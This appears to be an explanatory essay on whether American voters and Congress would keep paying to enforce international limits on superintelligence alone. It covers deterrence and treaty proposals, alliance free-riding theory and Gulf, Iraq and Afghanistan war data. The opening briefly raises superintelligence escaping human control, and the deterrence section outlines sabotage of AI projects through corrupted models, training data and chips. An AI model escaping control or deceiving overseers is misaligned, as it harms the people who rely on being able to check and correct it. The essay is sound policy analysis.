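# Would American politics sustain the cost of enforcing AI restraint alone?

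## What it would mean for the United States to enforce AI restraint alone

AI restraint means limiting the development of dangerous artificial intelligence. States can agree to such limits or impose them on one another by pressure or force. The debate is mostly about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers fear that it would escape human control, and others fear that it would give its owner power over everyone else. If either group is right, stopping a reckless project protects people in every country, including countries that did nothing to stop it.

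Proposals to stop AI projects by withholding chips, sabotaging computers or bombing data centers tend to leave much of the work to the United States, which has the intelligence agencies, the bombers and a strong hold on the chip trade. A sole enforcer is a state that bears nearly all the burden of imposing a limit that also benefits others. States that benefit without taking on a fair share of the burden are free riding. The usual remedy is burden-sharing, in which allies each contribute money and forces and accept part of the risk.

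The United States may well have the means to enforce AI restraint alone. Whether its voters, Congress and presidents would keep supporting that effort year after year, through changes of government, is a separate question. Two proposals describe enforcement in enough detail to show what the country would have to sustain.

### From spying to air strikes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. States deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The main target of this deterrence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

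Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages and breaking into staff phones. The next step is covert sabotage, in which bribed or blackmailed insiders corrupt a model or its training data, and hackers make chips fail more often than they should. The finished system then performs poorly, and its developers may never learn why. They cite as precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. The ladder then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

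Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They estimate that burying data centers out of reach would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is less confident that cyberattacks and other sabotage would be enough. If frontier projects became very resistant to them, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the paper regards that situation as dangerously unstable. The difference between sabotage and missile strikes matters a great deal in American politics, because an administration can fund a computer worm from a classified budget, but the public would notice if it bombed a data center in a nuclear-armed country.

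MAIM is also mutual. China can sabotage American projects on the same grounds, so the United States would be accepting limits on its own companies as well as enforcing them on others.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope that MAIM would hold off the most destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. They also expect that governments will not find sabotage difficult to justify at home once national security experts grasp the danger and norms shift. They support this mostly by analogy, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 and that the United States was already acting preemptively against Iran's nuclear program. The Iranian comparison is useful because it can be checked, but it is still a claim about security officials that they extend to voters.

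### A coalition in which nobody has to fight

The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that starts from the premise that building superintelligence by present methods would most likely end in "catastrophe" (*Summary*, 2026). Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, argued for it in a shorter conference paper of the same name in 2026.

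Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would prohibit runs of a size that companies have already completed. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The halt might last for decades.

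Under the draft, countries outside the coalition get no AI chips. If one of them continues developing AI anyway, members respond with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may use cyber sabotage, seize chips and take military action to destroy hardware.

Members "may" take these protective actions but don't have to, and they are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help watch countries outside the agreement. They promise not to retaliate against one another for a measured strike, but the country that is struck may have made no such promise. The coalition therefore gives an enforcer permission and some political cover, but doesn't settle who will do the enforcing.

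MIRI treats free riding mainly as a problem of membership. Monitoring outsiders costs money, which discourages small countries from joining, so the plan has wealthier members share the expense and has founders such as the United States and China do much of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive. Members also get access to supervised computing power, and outsiders face import bans on their AI services. These incentives give a country a reason to join, but no reason to send aircraft to enforce the agreement. A state could obey every rule, use the computing power and remain a member in good standing without ever risking a pilot.

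The United States could end up enforcing AI restraint alone without anyone planning it, either because China stayed out of the agreement or because the other members preferred to let someone else act. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. American restraint would therefore achieve little unless someone enforced restraint abroad.

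### What Americans would pay

The costs differ in kind, and each has its own politics:

- Money, for analysts, inspectors, hackers and, higher up the ladder, ships and aircraft.
- Lives, both of American service members and of people who work in or live near the targets.
- Retaliation. A government that loses a data center can go after American data centers or power plants, or after American bases and allies.
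- Higher prices, if fighting or counter-sanctions interrupt the trade in fuel, chips or minerals.
- Lost sales, since a chip embargo takes customers away from American firms. Existing export controls on AI chips already do this to some extent.
- Limits accepted at home. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and burden industry and financial markets.

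Voters see almost none of the cost of a covert operation, but higher fuel prices reach all of them within weeks. Lost sales fall on a few companies with strong reasons to lobby and the money to do it. The benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread over the whole world, and the better enforcement works, the less anyone will have seen of the danger. That imbalance probably harms long-run support more than the total cost does.

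### Would the largest state pay anyway?

One tradition in economics implies that American politics would sustain the cost, even if the United States acted only in its own interest. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) tries to explain why the United States carried so much of the cost of NATO. It starts from the premise that defense against a common enemy is a collective good, meaning that every ally benefits once it exists and protecting one more ally costs little or nothing.

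Suppose one more unit of defense costs *c* and is worth *v₁* to the first ally, *v₂* to the second, and so on. Each ally buys more only while its own *v* exceeds *c*. The alliance as a whole would do best to keep buying until the sum *v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ* fell to *c*. Because each ally ignores the benefit to the others, the alliance ends up with less defense than its members would jointly want.

The alliance also splits the cost of defense unevenly. The paper describes two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defense more, so it buys more. This is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. (The split is less extreme but still uneven once the model lets free protection make each country feel richer.) Applied to AI, the model predicts that if the United States has the most to lose from a rogue project, it will keep enforcing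 while others watch, and there will be less enforcement than the world needs.

American complaints would not achieve much either. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that the largest ally has little credibility when it threatens to stop paying, because it would lose the most by stopping. They also warn that pressing allies to pay "fair" shares is likely to be divisive and to hurt American interests in the long run.

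Their evidence was NATO members' defense spending. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between a country's size and the share it spent was 0.49, which is moderate and comes from a small sample. The United States also had military commitments far from Europe. Portugal, one of the poorest members, ranked second at 7.7%, and the paper notes that Portuguese forces were suppressing an independence movement in Angola. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years later, presents evidence against the argument and concludes that the meaning of the free-riding charge is still in doubt.

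The exception that the model predicts is more persuasive evidence. NATO members split the cost of shared depots and pipelines by agreed percentages, so each ally paid part of the cost of every addition. By the paper's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and about 74% of their combined military budgets, yet it paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Some of that gap has other causes, since the facilities were in Europe and the host countries kept them. Still, the gap suggests that how allies divide a cost can matter as much as how public-spirited they are.

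In the model, the one other thing that prevents free riding is extreme insecurity. A country that is frightened enough uses an ally's help to make itself safer, without cutting its own effort. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American help grew. If most governments came to fear superintelligence as Britain feared Germany in 1941, the sole-enforcer problem would largely go away.

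The model leaves out domestic politics. It treats a nation as a single buyer with clear preferences, although Olson and Zeckhauser note that governments find it hard to raise taxes enough to lift military spending far above its usual level.

### Leaders who would not, or could not

Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped to prepare the Marshall Plan, was less sure that the leading country will carry the burden. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) recounts the argument of his 1973 history of the Great Depression that a stable world economy needs one country ready to keep its markets open, lend in bad times and take on "an undue share of the burdens". Political scientists call such a country a hegemon, the strongest state in an international order, able to supply common benefits largely by itself. After the First World War, Britain was willing to lead but no longer could, and the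 United States, which could have, was not yet willing for political reasons. Kindleberger argued that the Depression was so deep and long because no country took on this role.

This case is awkward for the prediction that the largest state will bear the burden even if others don't. The United States had a great deal to lose from a world depression and the means to act, but it didn't. One reply is that Kindleberger was writing about trade and credit, where the burdens and the lobbies differ from those of military force. Another is that Americans did not see at the time how much they stood to lose. But then whether the largest state acts depends on what its public believes about the danger, and not just on how much it has to lose.

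A hegemon can also make other states contribute. Cohen explains that political scientists who took up Kindleberger's idea noticed that a dominant state could threaten to cut off trade or investment unless others shared the burden. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates this coercive version from the benevolent one and argues that both depend on the doubtful assumption that the other states cannot act together. Snidal uses simple models to show that if they can, a leader's decline may leave everyone better off and the burden more fairly divided.

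Very few states could take over a bombing campaign from the United States, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could keep a chip embargo going without Washington if they chose to. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the processors, and two of the three main memory suppliers are South Korean.

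### An invented example

Suppose that stopping a foreign project costs 150 and averts harm worth 1,000 (the units do not matter). Of that harm, 400 would have fallen on the United States and 600 on everybody else. If the danger is certain, the United States gains 250 by paying the whole cost, so, as in the Big Atlantis example, it should pay even if no ally contributes.

Now suppose voters think there is only a 30% chance that the danger is real. Their expected gain is then 30% of 400, or 120, which is less than the cost of 150, so paying alone no longer looks worthwhile. In general, the United States pays when *p × B > c*, where *p* is the probability voters assign to the danger, *B* is the American share of the harm and *c* is the American share of the cost. With *B* at 400 and *c* at 150, the two sides are equal when *p* is 150/400, or 37.5%.

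| Belief and arrangement | Believed US gain | US cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger certain, US pays everything | 400 | 150 | +250 |
| 30% chance, US pays everything | 120 | 150 | −30 |
| 30% chance, allies pay half | 120 | 75 | +45 |
| 30% chance, each state pays in proportion to its benefit | 120 | 60 | +60 |
| Danger certain, rival rebuilds twice, US pays for all three campaigns | 400 | 450 | −50 |

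If each state pays in proportion to its benefit, the United States pays less and the break-even level of belief in the danger falls from 37.5% to 15%, so a public that is quite doubtful about the danger would still support acting. At a belief of 30%, the rest of the world has a believed gain of 180, enough to cover the whole cost of 150 without the United States if the other states can organize themselves. None of them would act alone unless it had more than 500 at stake.

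Doubt also changes the bargaining, because the United States cannot credibly threaten to walk away if it is sure of the danger. If its voters think there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, the threat is credible because they want to walk away. The United States might then get money from allies who believe in the danger more strongly, or it might just stop enforcing.

The last row of the table is about time, because a rival can replace damaged chips and hire new staff, so one campaign may not be enough. If voters foresaw all three campaigns at the start, they would reject the first, even if they were certain of the danger. They would support all three if they believed each time that the current campaign was the last, but they would then have some reason to feel deceived.

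The calculation is crude because it assumes the country has one belief and one budget, when the soldiers, the chip companies and the people who buy fuel are different people. It also leaves out fairness. Many people will contribute to a common purpose only if others do too, a disposition known as conditional cooperation. Such voters might reject a bargain even if the calculation comes out in its favor.

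### What to look for in past cases

The United States has enforced limits abroad many times, sometimes with allies who paid and sometimes with almost none. To judge whether it would do the same for AI, it helps to know who paid in each case, how long the effort lasted, what Congress did, how public opinion changed, and why the effort ended.

"Who paid" covers troops and risk as well as money, since an ally can contribute a large sum without losing any troops. Duration has to be read together with the reason a campaign ended. If a campaign stopped after six weeks because its costs were mounting, that is quite strong evidence about patience, but if it stopped because it had succeeded, it is no evidence at all. For Congress, it is useful to distinguish members who voted for a campaign, members who voted to end it, and members who let it continue and kept funding it. Later polls are more informative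 than early ones, because the start of a war or crisis often brings a rally effect, a temporary rise in support for the president.

Olson and Zeckhauser's argument implies that American efforts would continue with or without allied help, as long as the stakes for the United States stay high. Kindleberger's interwar case suggests instead that some efforts would fail for lack of political will even while the United States still had the means. Comparing efforts with and without allies is an imperfect test, because allies choose which campaigns to join and may well prefer those that look legitimate, cheap and likely to succeed, which American voters would probably have favored anyway.

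## The Gulf War of 1990–91, which allies paid for

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and within days President George H. W. Bush began sending troops to Saudi Arabia, at first to defend the Saudis and later to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Many countries stood to benefit, especially buyers of Gulf oil, and they could have left the whole burden to the United States. But after Congress made clear that it expected them to pay, allied governments covered nearly 90% of the extra cost of the war.

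Allies sent forces as well as money. Conahan (1991) told Congress in *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that 36 countries had sent ground, air, naval or support units. (Desert Shield was the buildup and Desert Storm the war. Conahan worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress.) The Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies* puts Egypt's force in Saudi Arabia at some 30,000 troops and 400 tanks. British pilots lost five planes in low-level bombing runs. The United States still supplied most of the force, about 540,000 people.

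### A UN mandate and two close votes

On November 29 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 678, which allowed member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by January 15, 1991. On January 12 Congress passed an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a law that permits the president to fight a stated enemy or for a stated purpose. The House approved it by 250 votes to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47, so it would have failed if three senators had switched sides. Most Democrats voted no, and many wanted to give the trade embargo on Iraq more time to work.

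By then Bush had a UN mandate, a large coalition and allied pledges to cover most of the buildup's cost so far. A president could hardly expect much more outside help when asking Congress for a war, yet nearly half the Senate still refused. Allied money addressed the complaint that Americans were paying for other people's oil, but it did not reassure senators who expected thousands of American deaths.

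### Passing the hat

The first offers were small. On September 5, the West German government decided not to fund the force, though it would lend planes and ships to carry troops, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology *Wednesday, September 5, 1990* (1990). An angry opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, quoted a German official as saying that because the deployment was mostly American, "it should be paid for by one nation". Japan, which got almost 70% of its oil from the Middle East, had offered $1 billion.

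Bush sent Secretary of State James Baker to the Middle East and Europe to ask for more money, and Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady made a parallel trip. On September 6, Saudi Arabia pledged $500 million a month for the American military effort and $4 billion a year for countries hurt by the crisis, according to a declassified chronology on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's archive of Gulf War documents. The next day, Kuwait's exiled emir offered $5 billion.

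On September 12 the House took up an amendment by David Bonior, a Michigan Democrat, that capped American forces in Japan at 50,000 (Congressional Record, 1990). The cap would then fall by 5,000 each year unless the president certified that Japan had agreed to pay the direct costs of keeping those forces there, which Bonior put at nearly $5 billion a year. The president could waive the rule by declaring an emergency.

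The amendment was about bases in Japan, but the members who spoke for it also had the Gulf in mind. Barney Frank of Massachusetts pointed out that money is fungible, so whatever Japan paid for the bases could offset the cost of the war. John Kasich, an Ohio Republican, predicted that the measure would die in negotiations with the Senate but backed it as a message. David Martin of New York, who led the opposition, argued that the troops in Japan were there for America's defense too, but called Japan's meager offer "an absolute outrage". The House passed the amendment 370 to 53.

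Two days later Japan raised its offer by $3 billion. The day after that, West Germany raised its offer from less than $500 million, which had drawn angry complaints from Congress, to about $2 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bonn Hikes Aid for Gulf Effort to $2 Billion*. About half of the German money was for American operations, and the rest was economic aid for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Baker now counted more than $20 billion in pledges of both kinds, against a goal of $25 billion.

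The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress made a difference. Baker and Brady were already pressing both governments, and officials in Tokyo had presumably begun work on a $3 billion increase before the House voted. The two kinds of pressure probably worked together, since Baker could ask politely while Congress made threats.

Kasich's prediction was wrong. A softer version of the Bonior amendment became law in November as part of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1991* (1990). It kept the ceiling and the annual cut, but it excused Japan from paying the troops' own salaries and let the president waive the cut if he declared that doing so was in the national interest. Bush (1991) used this waiver the following May in *Memorandum on United States Armed Forces in Japan*.

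This episode bears on Olson and Zeckhauser's argument that the largest ally cannot credibly threaten to stop paying. In the House debate on Japan, members threatened to stop protecting Japan, not to abandon Kuwait. Japan valued that protection for itself, and the United States could in principle withdraw it from Japan alone. The threat was not entirely credible, as Martin's objection and Bush's waiver show, but a government that depends on American troops can't safely dismiss a threat backed by 370 members of the House.

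### Who paid, and in what

The pledges in Conahan's testimony of July 31, 1991 cover only support for the United States itself, in billions of dollars:

| Country | For 1990 | For 1991 | Total | Share of all pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3.3 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 31% |
| Kuwait | 2.5 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 30% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 8% |
| Japan | 1.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 19% |
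| Germany | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 12% |
| South Korea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1% |
| All countries | 9.7 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 100% |

The three Gulf monarchies promised more than two-thirds of the money. Japan and Germany promised most of the rest, and neither sent troops to fight Iraq.

Most of the support came as cash, but about $5.4 billion of the $46.1 billion that had arrived by the end of July was goods and services. The Gulf states supplied fuel, water, food and transport. Japan bought American-made computers and vehicles for the force, and Germany gave vehicles for detecting chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Pledge 88% of U.S. Gulf Costs for 1990*. The value of these goods is partly guesswork. For example, American officers did not know what Saudi fuel had cost the Saudis, and priced it at what the Pentagon had been paying for jet fuel.

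The share of the war that the allies paid for depends on how its cost is counted. Their $54 billion was 88% of the extra cost, the roughly $61 billion that the Pentagon would not otherwise have spent. The government needed less than that in new funding, because the Pentagon did not plan to replace every lost aircraft and donated fuel needed no budget. By that measure, the allies paid for practically everything. A later GAO report, *Desert Shield/Storm's Cost and Funding*, found that their cash pledges exceeded the funding requirement by almost $800 million and that a $15 billion reserve voted by Congress would not be needed.

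Conahan also put the full cost at more than $100 billion. This adds about $50 billion for paying, equipping and maintaining the force, and up to $10 billion for related items, such as forgiving $7 billion of Egyptian debt. The allies paid about half of this total. The extra cost is probably the best guide to the politics of a single war, since taxpayers would have funded the standing army anyway. Over decades, though, the full cost matters more, because a country that charges its allies only for fuel and ammunition still has to buy the aircraft.

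Collecting the money took patience. In January 1991 Japan pledged another $9 billion, which American officials took to be for the United States alone. The two governments had no formal written agreement, and in February Japan announced that the money was for the whole multinational force. The yen then fell, which cut the pledge's dollar value by almost $500 million, and $700 million went to other countries. Bush accepted Japan's interpretation in July. Saudi Arabia still owed $4.1 billion that month and had given no timetable for paying. It also had other large expenses. MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) put its spending on the war and associated costs at some $64 billion by August 1991, and its windfall from higher oil prices was much smaller than forecasters had projected.

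Yet allies had delivered 94% of their pledges by mid-November, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), and the American Legion (2011) gives the final total as $53.7 billion.

### Protection, threat or politics at home?

The Gulf monarchies' contributions are easy to explain. Kuwait was paying to end Iraq's occupation, Iraqi forces stood on Saudi Arabia's border, and all the monarchies relied on American protection. For this reason, Lee left the Arab contributors out of a study of why states followed the American lead in the crisis.

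In *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994) compared the contributions of the United States, Britain, France, Egypt, Germany and Japan, and asked which theory best predicted them. Olson and Zeckhauser's logic of collective action correctly implies that the United States would contribute a disproportionate share. It poorly predicts the contributions of the other five, which could easily have free ridden but did not.

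Exposure to the threat explains part of this, since states have more reason to help when the aggressor could harm them next. It explains Japan's contribution less well, because Japan was far from Iraq and could have counted on the United States to reopen the oil trade. But Japan could not easily offend the country that guaranteed its defense. Bennett and colleagues found that allies who depended heavily on the United States made sizable contributions even when the other theories predicted they would not.

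Domestic politics mostly determined whether allies contributed troops or money. Leaders who lacked public support for war were more reluctant to send troops, and those caught between Washington and their own voters sent money. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany said the constitution barred him from sending soldiers to the Gulf, and polls showed that most Germans opposed direct military involvement anyway. Most Japanese likewise supported their constitution's limits on the use of force. Public opinion constrained Egypt's president much less, and his government sent an army. The United States forgave Egypt's debt.

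Bennett and colleagues caution that six countries in one crisis can't settle the matter. They regard Japan as the closest to a decisive test, because its payment fits the dependence theory and contradicts the threat and collective-action theories. But Japan was so dependent on the United States that the dependence theory could hardly have failed there. A large payment from an ally that needed little American protection would have been stronger evidence, but they found no such case.

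### Public support

Americans were much less sure about going to war than people tend to remember. In October and November 1990, about seven in ten told Gallup that Bush should wait to see whether sanctions and diplomacy worked. By early January they were almost evenly split, with 46% for diplomacy and 49% for military action.

Mentioning the allies seemed to increase support for the war. In mid-January, 46% of Americans told Gallup that the situation was worth a war and 44% that it was not. When interviewers reminded people of the UN resolution giving Iraq a final chance, 62% favored "the United States and its allies" going to war if Iraq missed the deadline. One can't attribute the whole 16-point gap to burden-sharing, because the second question also mentioned the UN and assumed that Iraq had refused its last chance.

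Then the bombing began, and 79% approved that night, a clear rally effect, as Newport, Moore and Jones recalled in *Special Release*. When Bush ordered the ground attack in late February, 81% approved, according to a Gallup poll that the Los Angeles Times published in *THE GULF WAR*. Ten years later, Gallup still found that 63% thought the war justified and 31% did not. That durable majority was judging a quick victory, so it doesn't show how long Americans would have supported a war that was going badly.

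### An unusually good case for burden-sharing

Iraq invaded Kuwait openly, so nobody had to rely on an intelligence agency to know it had happened. Voters still disagreed about whether to fight over it, but they weren't being asked to pay for protection against a danger that might not exist.

The fighting was also short. It lasted about six weeks, with only four days of ground combat, and fewer than 150 Americans died in battle. The allies pledged money for 1990 and again for 1991, and the war ended before anyone had to ask for a third round. In a five-year campaign, Congress and the Japanese and German parliaments would have had to decide repeatedly whether to keep funding the war.

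The allies who paid were rich, most of them needed American protection, and several had oil fields at stake. Washington will not often find it this easy to get free riders to pay.

It is also unclear whether the United States would have kept its troops home without the allies' money. Bush sent them in August and collected most of the pledges afterwards, which is roughly what Olson and Zeckhauser would expect of the largest ally. The 370 votes in the House show that members strongly resented paying for others, but not that they would have brought the army home from Saudi Arabia if Japan had refused to pay.

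Finally, the UN mandate gave the coalition a clear stopping point, and Bush declared a ceasefire once the Iraqi army had left Kuwait. But in the same poll in which Americans approved of the ground attack, they wanted the fighting to continue until Saddam Hussein fell or Iraq lost the means to make war. Saddam stayed in power, and American aircraft kept patrolling Iraqi skies until the United States invaded in 2003.

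## Iraq, Afghanistan and the abandoned strike on Syria

The Gulf War ended too quickly to show how long Americans will support a costly campaign. The war in Afghanistan lasted twenty years and the war in Iraq almost nine, and pollsters asked about both throughout. Support for both wars fell a long way, but troops stayed for years afterward. In 2013, when the Iraq war was over and the war in Afghanistan was unpopular, President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve a much smaller operation, a strike on Syria, and probably didn't have the votes.

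### The effect of September 11

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. On October 7, the United States began bombing Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers had sheltered al-Qaeda. In a poll cited in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025), 90% of Americans approved of the bombing and 78% favored military action against other countries that harbored terrorists. In November, fewer than one in ten called sending troops to Afghanistan a mistake, according to Gallup's *More Americans Now View Afghanistan War as a Mistake*.

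A smaller, more partisan majority supported the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Gallup found 72% in favor. According to Pew Research Center (2011), 93% of Republicans supported the decision to use force that month, compared with 66% of independents and 59% of Democrats.

Americans had been hostile to Saddam Hussein for a decade before September 11, so the attacks don't explain the whole of that majority. *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, cites a Gallup poll from February 1999 in which 74% said they would support using force to remove him. Maxey gives the same figure for November 2001, and only 64% for late March 2003. If these polls are comparable, the attacks did little to change what Americans would accept in principle. They did make the matter seem more urgent and increase trust in the president. Bush's approval rating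 rose from 51% on September 10 to 90% by September 22, and the share of Americans who wanted their country to take an active part in world affairs rose from 61% in 1998 to 71% in 2002.

In October 2002 Congress authorized the Iraq war with 296 votes in the House and 77 in the Senate. That was 25 more senators than had backed the Gulf War, although this time the president had no comparable coalition and no money from allies.

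The surge in public feeling was brief. Maxey finds that by 2004 Americans rated most foreign-policy goals about as important as they had before the attacks. The share who thought ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism averaged 60% in the days after September 11, 44% in 2003 and 27% in 2009. The laws Congress passed in the meantime lasted much longer. In 2017 the government still cited the 2001 authorization as its legal basis for fighting in Syria.

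The Iraq war is, in one respect, the closest of all US uses of force to an attack on a foreign AI project. It was preventive, meant to stop a danger that was not yet imminent, and it rested on intelligence about hidden weapons programs. In June 2003, 69% of Americans believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the war began, but inspectors found no stockpiles. By 2005, half the public thought the war was a mistake, and a majority believed that the Bush administration had deliberately misled them.

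### How support fell

For years, Pew asked Americans whether using military force in Iraq was the right decision. These are some of the results, with the approximate number of American troops who had died by the time of each poll.

| Date | Right decision | American deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2003 | 71% | under 100 |
| March 2004 | 55% | 600 |
| October 2004 | 46% | 1,100 |
| December 2007 | 36% | 3,900 |
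| November 2011 | 48% | 4,500 |

Most of the fall in support came in the first nineteen months. The recovery in November 2011 followed Obama's announcement that the troops were leaving, a withdrawal that 75% of Americans supported. It didn't last, and in March 2023 only 36% thought that invading had been right, according to Air Force Times' *Polls show support for Iraq War drop in 20 years post invasion* (2023). The gap between the parties was more lasting. Fifteen years after the invasion, 61% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents still defended it, compared with 27% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents, as Stars and Stripes reported in *Americans divided over wisdom of invading Iraq in 2003, poll finds*.

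Support for the Afghan war fell much more slowly. The share calling it a mistake reached 49% in February 2014, dropped to 43% in August 2019 and was 47% in July 2021, just before the Taliban retook Kabul. Gallup never found a majority calling it a mistake while American troops were there. A year after the withdrawal, 58% of Democrats and 53% of independents called the war a mistake, but only 37% of Republicans did. Two years after the withdrawal, Sanders and Santana reported in *Republicans and Dems agree Afghanistan war wasn't worth it, poll shows* that members of both parties agreed the war had not been worth fighting.

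Support for continuing a war can rise even as more people regret starting it, because someone may well think that starting the war was foolish but losing it would be worse. Between March 2007 and February 2008, after Bush had sent extra troops and violence had begun to fall, the share of Americans who called the invasion of Iraq the wrong decision rose from 49% to 54%. Over the same period, the share who said the troops should stay also rose, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Attitudes Toward the War in Iraq* (2008).

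Public opposition also failed to end either war quickly. By 2005, a majority of Americans wanted a timetable for leaving Iraq, but the troops did not leave until the end of 2011, after a presidential election had put the other party in the White House. A president who has already sent an army abroad can keep it there for years despite the polls, and Congress kept funding the war during those years.

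### Who paid

The Pentagon counted 4,411 American deaths and 31,957 wounded in Operation Iraqi Freedom, its name for the Iraq war up to August 2010. More than 2,400 service members died in Afghanistan, according to The Hill's *Americans evenly divided on whether Afghanistan War was a mistake*.

The Costs of War Project at Brown University estimates in *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) that through 2021 the United States had spent or committed $8 trillion on the wars. This total covers operations in Pakistan, Syria and elsewhere as well as Iraq and Afghanistan, and only about $2.1 trillion of it is the Pentagon's dedicated war budget. The rest includes interest on war debt, homeland security, growth in the ordinary military budget, and roughly $2.2 trillion for the future care of veterans through 2050. Some of these items are debatable, since the Pentagon's budget might have grown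 anyway. But the wars plainly added to the cost of veterans' care, and leaving it out would understate what they cost.

The government borrowed most of the money for the wars. No president asked voters for a war tax, and much of the bill will fall on people who were children at the time. This probably made the wars easier to sustain, and it limits what we can learn from them about how well the public tolerates costs it feels at once, like expensive fuel.

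Allies took part in both wars. NATO invoked its mutual-defense clause after September 11, and more than 1,100 allied soldiers died in Afghanistan. Britain sent about 46,000 troops for the invasion of Iraq, but France and Germany opposed the war and the UN Security Council never approved it. No group of allies reimbursed the United States for either war the way the Gulf monarchies, Japan and Germany had for the Gulf War in 1991.

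The war in Afghanistan had more international backing than the war in Iraq and kept its public support longer, but the two wars differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of sharing the burden with allies. Maxey attributes the difference in public support to legitimacy, because the Afghan war responded to an attack on American soil and had broad foreign support, while the case for invading Iraq depended on weapons that did not exist. American soldiers also died in Iraq at several times the rate they did in Afghanistan.

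### Deaths, success or party

Political scientists have three main explanations for why support for a war declines, and the Iraq war became the test case for all three. Althaus (2014) reviewed the field and found scholars still divided over whether war deaths reduce support directly, only under certain conditions, or not at all.

John Mueller's explanation is the oldest. In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), he compared polls on Korea and Vietnam with the running total of American casualties and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties multiplied by ten. Support therefore falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. It is roughly *a* − 15 × log₁₀(casualties), where *a* depends on how popular the war was at the start. The steepness of this curve is one measure of casualty sensitivity, which is how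 far public support for a war falls as deaths mount.

The table above allows a rough check of Mueller's formula. Between March 2004 and December 2007, total American deaths in Iraq rose about 6.5-fold. The formula predicts that support would fall by 12 points, but it fell by 19. In 2005 Mueller remarked that support was falling much faster per death than it had in Korea or Vietnam, and suggested that Americans thought less was at stake. The formula does worse with the recovery in support in 2011, because it ties support to total deaths, which can't go down.

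It is also unclear how the death toll reaches people. *Awareness of Iraq War Fatalities Plummets* (Heimlich, 2008) reports that in March 2008, with the toll close to 4,000, only 28% of adults could say roughly how many Americans had died, down from 54% the previous August.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that Americans are more averse to defeat than to military deaths. They compared Bush's approval ratings with American deaths in Iraq from March 2003 to late 2004, and surveyed people on how many deaths they would accept. Approval rose during the invasion despite the deaths, fell as deaths mounted during the occupation, and hovered around 50% after the handover of sovereignty, though Americans kept dying at the same rate. In the surveys, the best predictor of tolerance for further deaths was whether a person expected the United States to succeed.

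The White House liked this theory. Feaver joined the National Security Council staff in 2005, and that November the administration published a strategy for victory in Iraq. The document's file properties listed him as its author, according to the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005).

Louis Klarevas criticized the theory the next year in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, an exchange with Gelpi and Reifler. He objected that approval ratings also reflect hurricanes and gas prices. More damagingly, polls from December 2005 to June 2006 showed that 54% to 60% of Americans expected the United States to win or succeed in Iraq, while about 60% disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. If expecting success were enough to sustain support, the two majorities should not have coexisted.

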